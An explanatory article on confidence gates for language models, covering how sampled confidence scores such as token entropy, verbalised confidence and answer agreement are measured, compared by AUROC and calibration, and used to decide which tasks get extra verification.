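# Using sampled confidence scores to decide when a task needs extra verification

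## What is a confidence gate?

A confidence gate is a rule for deciding which tasks get an extra check. A large language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and normally picks each token with some randomness. If it is given the same question eight times, it may reason in eight different ways and reach two or three different answers. Developers use this randomness by drawing several independent attempts, or samples, and choosing one answer from them. They can also use a verifier, which is anything that checks a candidate answer, such as unit tests, a second model, a trained scorer or a person. Because checking takes time and money, and the model is already right on many tasks, a gate sends only some tasks to the verifier. It runs in five steps.

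1. Draw N samples from the same model on the same task.
2. Attach a confidence score to each sample, a number that should rise with the sample's chance of being correct. The score may come from the model's token probabilities or from asking the model how sure it is, and the two need not agree.
3. Summarise the samples in one number. Common choices are the level (the average score), the spread (how much the scores differ) and the agreement (the share of samples that give the same answer).
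4. Compare that number with a threshold.
5. Accept an answer if the number clears the threshold. Otherwise send the task on, to more sampling, a verifier or a stronger model.

Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, built a gate of this kind, mostly around a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They score each sample by its token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens; low entropy counts as high confidence. They use only the end of each sample, where the answer is, drop samples of unusual length, and average over the rest. If a task's average entropy is low, they immediately return the sample with the lowest entropy as the answer. Otherwise, they send the task to a procedure that uses more compute.

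Gates can be much cruder. *MOSAIC* (2026) puts a question to three different models and accepts an answer if enough of them agree. Its strict setting requires all three to agree, and its looser one requires at least two. Otherwise, a further model combines the answers.

A gate can also use the confidence score from a single cheap call. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studies such a gate for deciding which of two responses is better. JEV, a fast commercial service, gives a verdict and a probability, and if the probability is low, GPT-6 judges the pair instead. On 1,610 held-out pairs, with JEV judging each pair in both orders and the threshold fixed in advance, the gate sent 31% of pairs to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of GPT-6's fee. On harder work, the same gate had to send far more pairs to GPT-6.

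### Where the idea comes from

Classifiers that can decline to answer are much older than language models. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues credit Chow and Hellman, who both published in 1970, with the early work. Chow's pattern recognition paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for declining and the general relation between how often a system refuses and how often it errs. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates the rule for two classes. If a refusal is 0.2 times as bad as an error, the system should answer only when one class has a probability above 0.8.

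The survey also separates the predictor, which produces the answer, from the rejector, which decides whether the answer goes out. A confidence gate is a rejector that works from the predictor's own output, so its quality depends heavily on the quality of the confidence measure. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons to refuse an answer. The model may be unable to answer the input reliably, or the input may be unlike anything in the training data.

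Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the sampling half of the procedure in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had models write out their reasoning, drew 40 samples per question and submitted the most common final answer. They expected correct lines of reasoning to reach the same answer more often than mistaken ones, even when the steps differed. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, this majority vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. They also found that the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer tracked accuracy closely on GSM8K, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign of doubt, so the same samples can provide both an answer and a confidence score.

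*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) measured the correlation between agreement and the correctness of the majority answer in twelve settings. The correlation was always positive but never above 0.6, so a rule that accepts every high-agreement answer will accept a fair number of wrong ones.

### Task difficulty as a share of correct samples

If n of a model's N samples on a task are correct, the share n/N is a natural measure of how hard the task is for that model, with a lower share meaning a harder task. A problem that a small model can't solve may be trivial for a large one. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) reports that the average share of correct samples on the competition problems of the MATH benchmark was 0.27 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 0.48 for the 70-billion version. Computing n/N requires an answer key, which a gate doesn't have, so it uses confidence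 scores instead.

Giannone and colleagues report how many of 32 samples were correct for each of 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. More than half the samples were correct on 16 problems, none were correct on 3, and between 1 and 15 were correct on the other 11. The right next step for a task depends on where it falls in this range.

When many of the samples for a task are correct, the right answer will usually win a vote, and more samples or a verifier would mostly confirm it. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026), which tests a way of pruning weak samples before the vote, sorted problems by the share of 32 samples that were correct. Above one half, accuracy was already at its ceiling. Pruning helped when the share was between zero and a quarter, where it beat an ordinary vote by 4.8 to 5.8 points.

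When only a few samples are correct, the model can produce the answer, but a vote may well miss it. One of the AIME problems asks how many ways there are to place black and white chips on a five-by-five grid under certain rules. The answer is 902, which only one of the 32 samples reached. Eleven samples gave 2 and five gave 1022, so a majority vote returns 2. Picking the most confident sample also fails, because eleven wrong samples had lower entropy toward the end than the correct one.

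Drawing more samples here raises coverage, the chance that at least one of N samples is correct, but makes the vote less accurate. If each sample is right with probability p, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N, so with p at 1/32 it is 64% for 32 samples and 98% for 128. Bay and Yearick prove that as N grows, a vote settles on the answer the model gives most often, so where that answer is wrong, extra samples make the vote more likely to pick it. Tasks of this kind need either a way to recognise a correct answer among many wrong ones or a way to steer sampling towards promising lines of reasoning while they are still in progress.

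Voting can succeed even when fewer than half of the samples are correct, because the wrong answers are often split among several values. Bay and Yearick examined 256 samples per problem from a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on 500 MATH problems. The correct answer had a majority on only 20% of the problems, but it was the most common answer on 45%, so voting got those right. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, was 88%, so a good verifier could improve on voting by up to 43 percentage points.

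When almost no samples are correct, even a perfect verifier is unlikely to find a correct answer among them. It can reject all 32 candidates, which helps if a wrong one would otherwise be submitted, but it cannot supply an answer. The attempt has to change, through a hint, a stronger model or a person. Giannone and colleagues tried hints from a larger model that had no access to the answer. On the chip problem, two of eight hinted samples reached 902, though both repeated the same line of reasoning.

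The scores may not be enough to determine which of these remedies a task needs. The chip problem, with its one correct sample, had an average entropy of 0.36. The three problems with no correct samples had 0.35, 0.32 and 0.29. All four look hard, and the entropies don't distinguish the chip problem, where a verifier could help, from the others, where it would be useless.

### Choosing, trusting and spending

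Three decisions around a confidence gate are easy to confuse: which sample to submit, whether to trust it, and how much more work to do on the task. To see how they differ, suppose a model attempts an arithmetic problem eight times, with these results.

| Answer | Confidence scores | Vote share | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 | 5/8 = 62.5% | 0.66 | 0.70 |
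| 36 | 0.95, 0.6, 0.6 | 3/8 = 37.5% | 0.72 | 0.95 |

The eight scores add up to 5.45, so the level is 5.45/8, or about 0.68. The spread is the standard deviation of the scores (the square root of the average squared distance from the level), which is about 0.11. The single score of 0.95 accounts for nearly three quarters of the variance. The margin, the winner's vote share minus the runner-up's, is 25 percentage points.

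The obvious methods disagree on which sample to submit. Majority vote picks 42, but confidence-based selection, which submits the sample with the highest score, picks 36. Adding up the scores for each answer also picks 42, by 3.30 to 2.15. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) proposes a weighted vote of this sort, with an adjustable setting for how much differences in score count. At one extreme, the method becomes a plain vote. If the setting is moved far enough the other way, the one sample that scored 0.95 outweighs all five votes for 42.

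Averaging the scores behind each answer would favour 36, but averaging seems to be a bad idea in general because it ignores how many votes each answer received. When Wang and colleagues averaged length-adjusted token probabilities on GSM8K, accuracy was 22.1%, compared with 74.4% for the plain vote.

Whether to trust the chosen answer is a separate decision, and here it depends on which summary the gate uses. A gate that requires a level of 0.75 rejects this task, while one that requires 60% agreement accepts 42. Both rules are reasonable for these eight samples, and the table doesn't show which number is correct. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) deliberately separates this decision from the choice of answer. Its method samples at several settings of temperature, which controls randomness, and stops early on a question when at least 80% of the samples agree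 within every temperature and the winning answers all match. It uses those votes to find the easy questions, not to pick the final answer.

Gating should be kept separate from choosing a sample because it compares scores across tasks rather than within one task. A score that was 0.9 for every sample on easy tasks and 0.5 for every sample on hard ones would make an excellent gate, but it would be useless for choosing between samples.

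If a task fails the gate, someone still has to choose the next step. Drawing eight more samples would give a better estimate of the vote shares, but that helps only if the most common answer is right. Substituting 42 and 36 back into the problem might settle it with very little computation. Many systems fix the next step in advance. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (Charalampakos, Alam and colleagues, 2026) analyses the simplest arrangement, in which a low-compute model always answers first and one particular high-compute model takes over whenever the confidence score falls below a threshold. This is easy to run and reason about, but every rejected task gets the same treatment, whether it needed a verifier, a hint or a few more samples.

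### Measuring a gate

AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose we use low confidence to detect errors. Two wrong answers have confidence scores of 0.5 and 0.8, and three right answers have 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The wrong answer has the lower score in four of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one right answer, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. Li and colleagues report that JEV's confidence detects its own errors with an AUROC of 0.84 on pairs of responses written in matching styles and 0.76 on pairs where the wrong response had the more elaborate style.

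AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, but a gate uses only one, and precision and recall measure how well the gate works at that threshold. Suppose 20 tasks in a batch of 100 are hard, and the gate flags 25 tasks, 15 of them hard. Precision is the share of flagged tasks that are hard, 15/25 or 60%. Recall is the share of hard tasks that the gate flags, 15/20 or 75%. Low precision means that many of the checks go to easy tasks, and low recall means that many hard tasks go unchecked. Changing the threshold to flag more tasks raises recall or leaves it unchanged, but usually lowers precision.

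Confidence scores are calibrated when they match how often the answers are correct. If a model gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.8 each, about 40 should be correct; if only 30 are, the model is overconfident by 20 points. A common summary measure, expected calibration error, groups answers into bands by score and averages the gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each band.

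A score can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Halving every score from a well-calibrated model leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the order is the same, but makes the scores badly calibrated, because answers that are right 90% of the time now score 0.45. A gate can still work with these scores if its builder sets the threshold by trial on tasks with known answers, but not if the threshold comes from a rule like Chow's, which requires the score to be a true probability.

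## Which confidence scores can be sampled, and do they agree?

A gate's confidence scores usually come from one of four sources: the model's stated confidence, its later judgement of a finished answer, its token probabilities, or the agreement among several samples. These scores require different amounts of compute and different levels of access to the model, and they often rank the same answers differently.

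### Where the scores come from

Verbalised confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes when a prompt asks how sure it is. The prompt usually requests it together with the answer, so it adds only a few tokens to a call the user is already making. It also requires only text output, which is useful because the companies that sell the strongest models often withhold token probabilities, as *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out. The request should come after the model has worked out an answer. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the confidence that models gave before and after solving a problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, confidence given beforehand had an AUROC of 0.500, which is no better than chance, while confidence given afterwards had an AUROC of 0.791.

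The model can also judge its answer afterwards. In a second call, it sees the question and its own answer, which is now fixed, and is asked whether the answer is true. The resulting score, called P(True), is the probability of "True" as the next token if token probabilities are available; otherwise, it is a number the model reports. The second call takes little compute if it contains only the question and the answer, but much more if the model has to reread its reasoning. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tried three prompts that made open reasoning models reread their whole chain of reasoning. On mathematics, the best prompt had an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.732 for asking for a confidence number with the answer, so the gain hardly justifies the extra pass.

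Token scores use the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens as it writes. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) takes the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so that long answers don't score lower merely for being long. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the geometric mean is the cube root of their product, 0.36, or about 0.71. Token entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the candidates for the next token, so two equally likely tokens give 1 bit and a 90–10 split gives 0.47 bits. Both scores need almost no extra computation for each sample, but they are available only if the provider releases the probabilities.

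Answer-token probabilities suit some models better than others. Kumaran (2026) notes in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that when a model reasons at length, its uncertainty is spread along the chain of reasoning, and the probability of the final answer token captures little of it. In four models that answered without reasoning first, the answer token's probability separated right from wrong answers better than verbalised confidence did. In reasoning models, verbalised confidence did better in four of seven comparisons.

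Agreement can be computed from text alone, but it requires multiple samples, and ten samples take about ten times as much compute as one. If the system already draws those samples for a vote, the score needs no extra sampling. Measuring agreement also requires a rule for when two answers count as the same. This is trivial for numbers and multiple choice, but free-text answers have to be grouped by meaning. The score is also coarse. If three extra samples each either match the original answer or don't, the score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

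*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026) classes verbalised confidence and agreement as black-box signals and token probabilities as white-box signals. The white-box group also includes scores from the model's internal activations. These scores usually need a trained classifier, and they require the model's weights, so customers of a commercial model can't use them.

Any of these scores can come from a single sample except agreement, which requires more than one. When a gate averages verbalised confidence across samples, it can use all of them or just those that gave the majority answer, as Del and colleagues do.

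### How much the wording matters

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's verbalised confidence stays consistent when the prompt asks for it differently. Five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, each answered 500 questions from each of six sets: PopQA questions on popular subjects, PopQA questions on obscure subjects, harder factual questions from SimpleQA, grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, easy MATH problems and hard MATH problems.

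The researchers asked for confidence in three formats: a whole number from 0 to 100, a choice among five labels running from "certain" to "no idea", and a decision to answer or pass. In the last format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one −2 and a pass 0. If all three measured the same underlying confidence, they should put the questions in roughly the same order. The researchers had preregistered a minimum rank correlation of 0.60, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The number and the labels correlated at 0.13, the labels and the pass decision at 0.25, and the number and the pass decision at −0.07.

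Under that scoring rule, the expected score for answering is p − 2(1 − p), which is positive whenever p, the chance of being right, is above two thirds. A model that was really 90% sure should therefore never pass. The models gave a confidence score of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, but they passed in 26.8% of those 13,121 when offered the choice, so the scores can't be taken literally. They also leave very little room for ranking cases, because nearly nine tenths of them fall in the top tenth of the scale.

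Token scores also depend on wording. Kim and Kang tested five open models on four question sets, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the text in front of it when they measured its probability. The token score had an average AUROC of 0.568 with the bare question in front and 0.757 with the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Verbalised confidence had 0.702 for the same answers, so either score can look better depending on the text used. Changing that text clearly changed which score was better in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

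This probably explains some of the contradictory findings in earlier comparisons of the two. It is less of a problem for a gate, which can read the probabilities while the model generates the answer. Kim and Kang also found that the probabilities rank answers best when read during generation.

### Calibration and resolution

Ghosh and colleagues also compared verbalised confidence with agreement among ten samples, and the result depends on whether one wants a score to be calibrated or to separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 tasks right. A score of 0.5 for every task is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for gating because it is the same for every task. Another score gives 0.95 to 50 tasks, of which the model gets 40 right, and 0.05 to the other 50, of which it gets 10 right. This score is badly calibrated, because the groups are right 80% and 20% of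 the time, so it is off by 15 points in each. But it separates right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.80 against 0.50 for the constant score.

Resolution measures this sorting. Group the tasks by score, take the squared difference between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, and average these, weighted by group size. The constant score has a resolution of 0, and the cruder one has 0.3², or 0.09. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), combines calibration and resolution:

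Brier score = calibration error (squared) − resolution + p(1 − p)

Here p is the overall accuracy, so the last term depends only on how many tasks the model gets right. A lower total is better. The constant score gets 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, while the badly calibrated score does much better, with 0.0225 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.1825.

The Qwen models showed a similar pattern. On 842 questions that had all the scores, verbalised confidence, taken from the five labels, was better calibrated than agreement, with an expected calibration error of 0.033 against 0.068. But agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). A classifier trained on the models' internal activations had a resolution between the two, at 0.052.

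Verbalised confidence was well calibrated mostly because its scores stayed low. After the researchers recalibrated the scores on separate questions, verbalised confidence never rose above 0.50 in nine of the ten combinations of model and task set behind these figures. The models answered only 28% of the questions correctly, so scores that stay near that rate have a small calibration error. This kind of recalibration can correct the scale of a score, but it can't add information about which answers are right. A builder who chose between the two scores by calibration error would pick the wrong one for deciding which tasks need extra verification.

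### A conflicting result

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found nearly the reverse. They tested two commercial models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Each model gave a short answer with a confidence figure, judged the answer in a second call, and then answered the question three more times. Agreement was the share of those three answers that matched the original. The AUROCs on 99 questions were as follows.

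| Score | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence, given with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| P(True), as a number from a second call | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more samples | 0.765 | 0.790 |
| Average of verbalised confidence and agreement | 0.973 | 0.926 |

On these figures, the score that takes the least compute beats one that needs three extra samples. DeepSeek's P(True) scores ranked its answers well despite being poorly calibrated. They averaged 0.776, which was far too low given that 91% of the answers were right.

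The figures rest on very few mistakes, nine for DeepSeek and eight for Sonnet. AUROC is the average, across wrong answers, of the share of right answers that score higher. With nine errors, moving one wrong answer from the bottom of the ranking to the top lowers AUROC by 0.11. DeepSeek's gap of 0.19 between verbalised confidence and agreement equals less than two such moves, and Sonnet's gap of 0.15 equals little more than one. Some wrong answers also matched all three extra samples, so no threshold on agreement can catch them.

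With so few errors, scoring mistakes also matter. Meyer and colleagues checked by hand every answer that automatic scoring had marked wrong. Four of DeepSeek's 14 apparent errors and three of Sonnet's 12 turned out to be correct, often because the model had written a name differently from the answer key, and they dropped one disputed question. A right answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence, so without this check they would have understated how good the confidence scores were. They didn't do the same check on answers marked right.

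Wording affected these scores too. The researchers kept each answer fixed and asked for P(True) again in two other ways, once with a paraphrase and once by asking for the chance that the answer was wrong. The scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, which flipped between 4% and 9% of the decisions at a threshold of 0.8. That is four to nine of the 99 questions, about as many as either model got wrong. Neither new wording was consistently better. The paraphrase raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944 but lowered Sonnet's from 0.959 to 0.927.

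### What could explain the conflict

The two studies differ in almost every respect that might matter. Ghosh and colleagues took ten samples from small open models on both reasoning and factual tasks, and the models were usually wrong on the matched questions. Meyer and colleagues took three samples from much more capable commercial models on trivia alone, and the models were right over 90% of the time. No single experiment varies all of these factors, but several vary one or two.

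The number of samples matters. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time, three further samples will all repeat it 22% of the time, and ten will do so 0.6% of the time. Del and colleagues measured the effect on three mid-sized open reasoning models, the largest with 30 billion parameters. Averaged over their mathematics tasks, the AUROC of agreement rose from 0.706 with two samples to 0.794 with eight. The AUROC of verbalised confidence also rose, from 0.713 with one sample to 0.814 with eight, so it stayed ahead. With eight samples, verbalised confidence was ahead on average in the sciences (0.783 against 0.755) and the humanities (0.726 against 0.713) too. More samples would probably have narrowed the gap that Meyer and colleagues found without closing it.

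Some tasks are exceptions to these averages. On 60 AIME competition problems, agreement between two samples had an AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.672 for verbalised confidence from the same samples. Agreement also did better on law questions, where verbalised confidence never got above 0.60. So which score is better can depend on the task, even when the models and the number of samples stay the same.

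The kind of model seems to matter at least as much. When Del and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b with long and short reasoning, agreement was a markedly weaker signal of correctness with long reasoning, while verbalised confidence was not. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) may explain why, as it reports that reasoning pushes a model's mistakes towards the same wrong answer. The Qwen2.5 models predate training for this kind of reasoning. A small test of GPT-4.1-mini, which also isn't a reasoning model, gave results in the same direction as Ghosh and colleagues'. On 50 graduate-level science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* reports a rank correlation with correctness of 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for verbalised confidence and 0.19 for P(True). These estimates are uncertain enough that their order could easily be due to chance, and the verbalised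 figure covers only the 39 questions on which the model gave a usable number.

Size may explain much of the weakness of verbalised confidence in the Qwen models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 commercial models on 200 multiple-choice questions and found that the larger model of a generation consistently had the better Brier score. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, which is worse than the 0.1875 a model would get by guessing at random and always giving its confidence as 25%.

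Most likely, verbalised confidence is a poor score in small models and a fairly good one in many large ones, while agreement is somewhat less useful in models that reason at length. A builder who already draws two samples can combine the two scores. Del and colleagues took the plain average of agreement and verbalised confidence. With two samples, the average reached an AUROC of 0.842 on mathematics, higher than either score alone with eight. It reached 0.802 in the sciences and 0.749 in the humanities, again higher than either alone. The exact weights hardly mattered. The gain was largest where the two scores were least correlated, which fits the idea that each detects errors the other misses. Meyer and colleagues found that a similar average helped DeepSeek and hurt Sonnet, but with eight or nine errors, neither change was distinguishable from chance.

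### Confidence and commitment

There is also some doubt about what verbalised confidence measures. Kumaran had models answer a question and rate their confidence, without telling them that a separate second step would follow. In that step, each model saw its answer again and chose either to give it to a fictitious user or to reply "I don't know". The same confidence rating could then be used to predict both whether the answer was right and whether the model would choose to give it.

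It predicted the decision to commit much better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC that was 0.16 higher on average across eight models, four sets of questions and several prompts. The gap was about the same in reasoning models as in the others. Token probabilities predicted commitment and correctness about equally well.

If a model commits whenever its confidence is above some level, confidence will predict the decision better than it predicts correctness, even if it is a genuine estimate of correctness. To test whether this explains the gap, Kumaran removed from verbalised confidence everything that token probability could account for. In the four models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted commitment, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49. A genuine but noisy estimate of correctness shouldn't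 leave a remainder like that. The test assumes that token probability captures most of the evidence about correctness, which is reasonable for these four models but much less so for the reasoning models.

An earlier experiment, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the link between confidence and behaviour is causal. Gemma 3 27B declined fewer questions when the researchers shifted its internal activations in the direction associated with high confidence, and more when they shifted them the other way.

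These findings seem at odds with the Qwen results, in which the 0–100 score had almost no relation to the choice to answer or pass. Saturation probably explains the difference. One of Kumaran's models, Gemma 4 31B, gave a confidence of 100 on more than 98% of the questions in one set, and there too the score predicted nothing. A labelled scale kept more of the information in both studies. A gate that relies on verbalised confidence may pass answers the model is disposed to defend, including wrong ones. The score still has some use, since the models committed to right answers more often than to wrong ones, but this risk is a reason to test it against correct answers before relying on it.

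### Tests on frontier models

Most tests of the strongest models of 2026 cover only verbalised confidence. One of the more demanding is *EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), in which agents use decades of raw satellite data to work out what changed on the ground. Twelve models each reported a confidence between 0 and 1 with every answer. The AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.85, so every model's scores separated correct from incorrect answers better than chance, but the models used the scale very differently. The table includes only runs in which the model gave a substantive answer.

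| Model | AUROC | Share of answers at 0.9 or above | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.85 | 36.5% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.79 | 1.9% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.79 | 54.6% | 97.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 45.4% | 98.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 | 89.1% | 84.9% |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 0.63 | 36.4% | 80.9% |

Confidence scores from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol are equally good at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, yet a gate with a threshold of 0.9 would accept more than half of the answers from one model and almost none from the other. When Opus 5.5's confidence was below 0.7, it was still right 79% of the time.

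*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) asked models to name the author of a text, and again found that Claude models reported lower confidence relative to their accuracy than other models did. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person 27% of the time, with an average confidence of 17.5%. On the quarter of texts where its confidence was 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time, so a threshold as low as 25% would have worked well. Gemini 4 Carbon gave a confidence of 25% or more about as often, but was right on only 53% of those texts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 5% of the time, with an average confidence of 43%.

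On some tasks, the score is not a useful guide to whether an answer is correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on guessing a writer's age. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5 and negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4o, which were more confident when they were wrong. Confidence predicted which model had given an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

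Newer models give better confidence scores on some tasks. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), most of the models tested in June were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points. The confidence of GPT-5.6-sol, tested in July, was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. The July models' scores also separated right answers from wrong ones better. But in a question-answering test reported in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly all its answers confidence scores above 90%. Those scores averaged about 98%, and about 82% of those answers were right. So good calibration on one task is weak evidence of good calibration on another, even for the same model.

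## Does low average confidence mean a task is hard?

If low average confidence marks hard tasks, sorting tasks by average confidence should put the ones a model rarely solves at the low end. Giannone and colleagues tested this on five sets of competition problems, three from AIME and two from HMMT, a student contest run by Harvard and MIT.

1. Qwen3-4B-Instruct attempted each problem 32 times.
2. The researchers removed the 5% of samples with the most extreme lengths.
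3. They averaged the token entropy over the last 2,048 tokens of each remaining sample (or the whole sample, if it was shorter) and then over the samples, which gave one number per problem.
4. They counted a problem as hard if at most two of its 32 samples were correct.
5. They computed the AUROC, which here is the chance that a random hard problem has a higher average entropy than a random easier one.

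They ran the test four times with different random seeds. The table gives averages over the four runs.

| Problem set | Problems | Hard problems | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 5.2 | 0.951 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 10.0 | 0.850 |
| AIME 2026 | 30 | 7.2 | 0.952 |
| HMMT 2025 | 30 | 16.0 | 0.792 |
| HMMT 2026 | 33 | 19.5 | 0.807 |

Entropy ranked the problems much better than chance on every set, but the sets are small. AIME 2024 had only about five hard problems, so moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by about 0.2. The results varied little between runs, but every run used the same problems, so the small variation doesn't show how well entropy would rank new ones. With the 16 hard problems and 14 easier ones in HMMT 2025, an AUROC of 0.79 has a standard error of about 0.08, so the gap between AIME 2024 and HMMT 2025 could be due to chance. A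 gate also needs a cutoff, and the one Giannone and colleagues chose missed most of the hard HMMT problems.

In their problem-by-problem figures for one AIME 2024 run, the four hard problems, which the model almost never solved, had the four highest entropies, giving an AUROC of 1.00. Entropy was a mediocre guide to the rest. One problem with 31 correct samples had an average entropy of 0.27, the same as a problem with three, and another with 13 correct samples had an entropy of only 0.11. Across all 30 problems, the rank correlation between entropy and the number of correct samples is about −0.49. This limits entropy's usefulness as a gate, because a verifier can help most on problems with a few correct samples.

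### Does entropy add anything to answer length?

Models also tend to write more when a problem is hard. On AIME 2024, average entropy was 1.74 times as high on hard problems as on easier ones, and the average response was 1.85 times as long. If length identifies hard problems as well as entropy does, a gate could count tokens instead, which doesn't require access to the model's probabilities.

Giannone and colleagues don't report an AUROC for length alone, so their test doesn't show whether entropy adds anything. The two ratios don't show this either, because a score can differ greatly on average between two groups and still overlap a lot. But the problem-by-problem figures allow a rough comparison. With their definition of hard, which is at most two correct samples, length has an AUROC of 0.90 and entropy 1.00. Two easier problems, each with three correct samples, had longer samples than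 any hard one. If problems with three correct samples also count as hard, length has an AUROC of 0.96 and entropy 0.91. Length also has the stronger rank correlation with the number of correct samples, at about −0.70. With 30 problems and one run, this doesn't show that length is better, but the case for entropy over length on AIME 2024 depends on whether problems with three correct samples count as hard.

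*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* tested length on a larger scale, with eight open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and eight samples per problem. Length predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on mathematics problems with open-ended answers, but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions, probably because answers to those vary less in length. Earlier work by Devic and colleagues had attributed length's predictive value to reasoning training. In the newer test, however, length did equally well on the MATH problems for reasoning models (0.872 on average) and non-reasoning models (0.878), so question format seems to matter more than training.

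Length also carried over badly from one set of questions to another. Its AUROC was 0.079 to 0.220 lower on the other four sets than on the MATH problems, and for most of the models it fell more than any other score did. A length threshold chosen on one kind of task will probably be wrong for another. The AUROC of token entropy, measured on the tokens of the answer, ranged from 0.389 to 0.803 within a single model, depending on the question set. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the more confident answers were more often wrong.

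To find out whether a score adds anything to length, one can remove the part of the score that length predicts and see whether the rest is still useful. The same paper did this for the number of hedging words, such as "maybe" and "wait", in samples from Qwen3-8B. The count's AUROC on the MATH problems fell from 0.807 to 0.474 after the adjustment, so the count was useful only because longer answers contain more hedging. The paper recommends reporting the result for length alone beside that of any new confidence score. The entropy ranking should also be compared with length alone.

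Average entropy can also change with length for reasons unrelated to confidence. *U-Space* (2026), a study of where uncertainty arises in a model's output, tested this by adding filler to the reasoning while keeping the question and answer fixed. Average scores moved towards the filler's own average. For example, if 1,000 tokens have an average entropy of 0.4 and the model adds 1,000 filler tokens at 0.1, the average falls to 0.25, although the model is no surer of its answer. Using only the last 2,048 tokens, as Giannone and colleagues do, limits this effect but doesn't remove it, because that window still includes the early exploration in a short sample but only the end of a long one.

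### Ranking tasks and ranking answers

The AIME and HMMT results compare different problems, since each problem has a single average. They don't show that the more confident of two answers to the same problem is more likely to be right. A test that pools samples from many tasks can easily hide the difference between these two comparisons.

In the earlier example, the score is 0.9 for every sample on easy tasks and 0.5 for every sample on hard ones. Suppose a model attempts one task of each kind ten times and gets nine samples right on the easy task and one on the hard task. Pooling the 20 samples gives 100 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The score ranks 81 pairs correctly, ranks one incorrectly and ties on 18. With each tie counted as half, the AUROC is 0.90. But within either task it is 0.50, because all ten samples have the same score.

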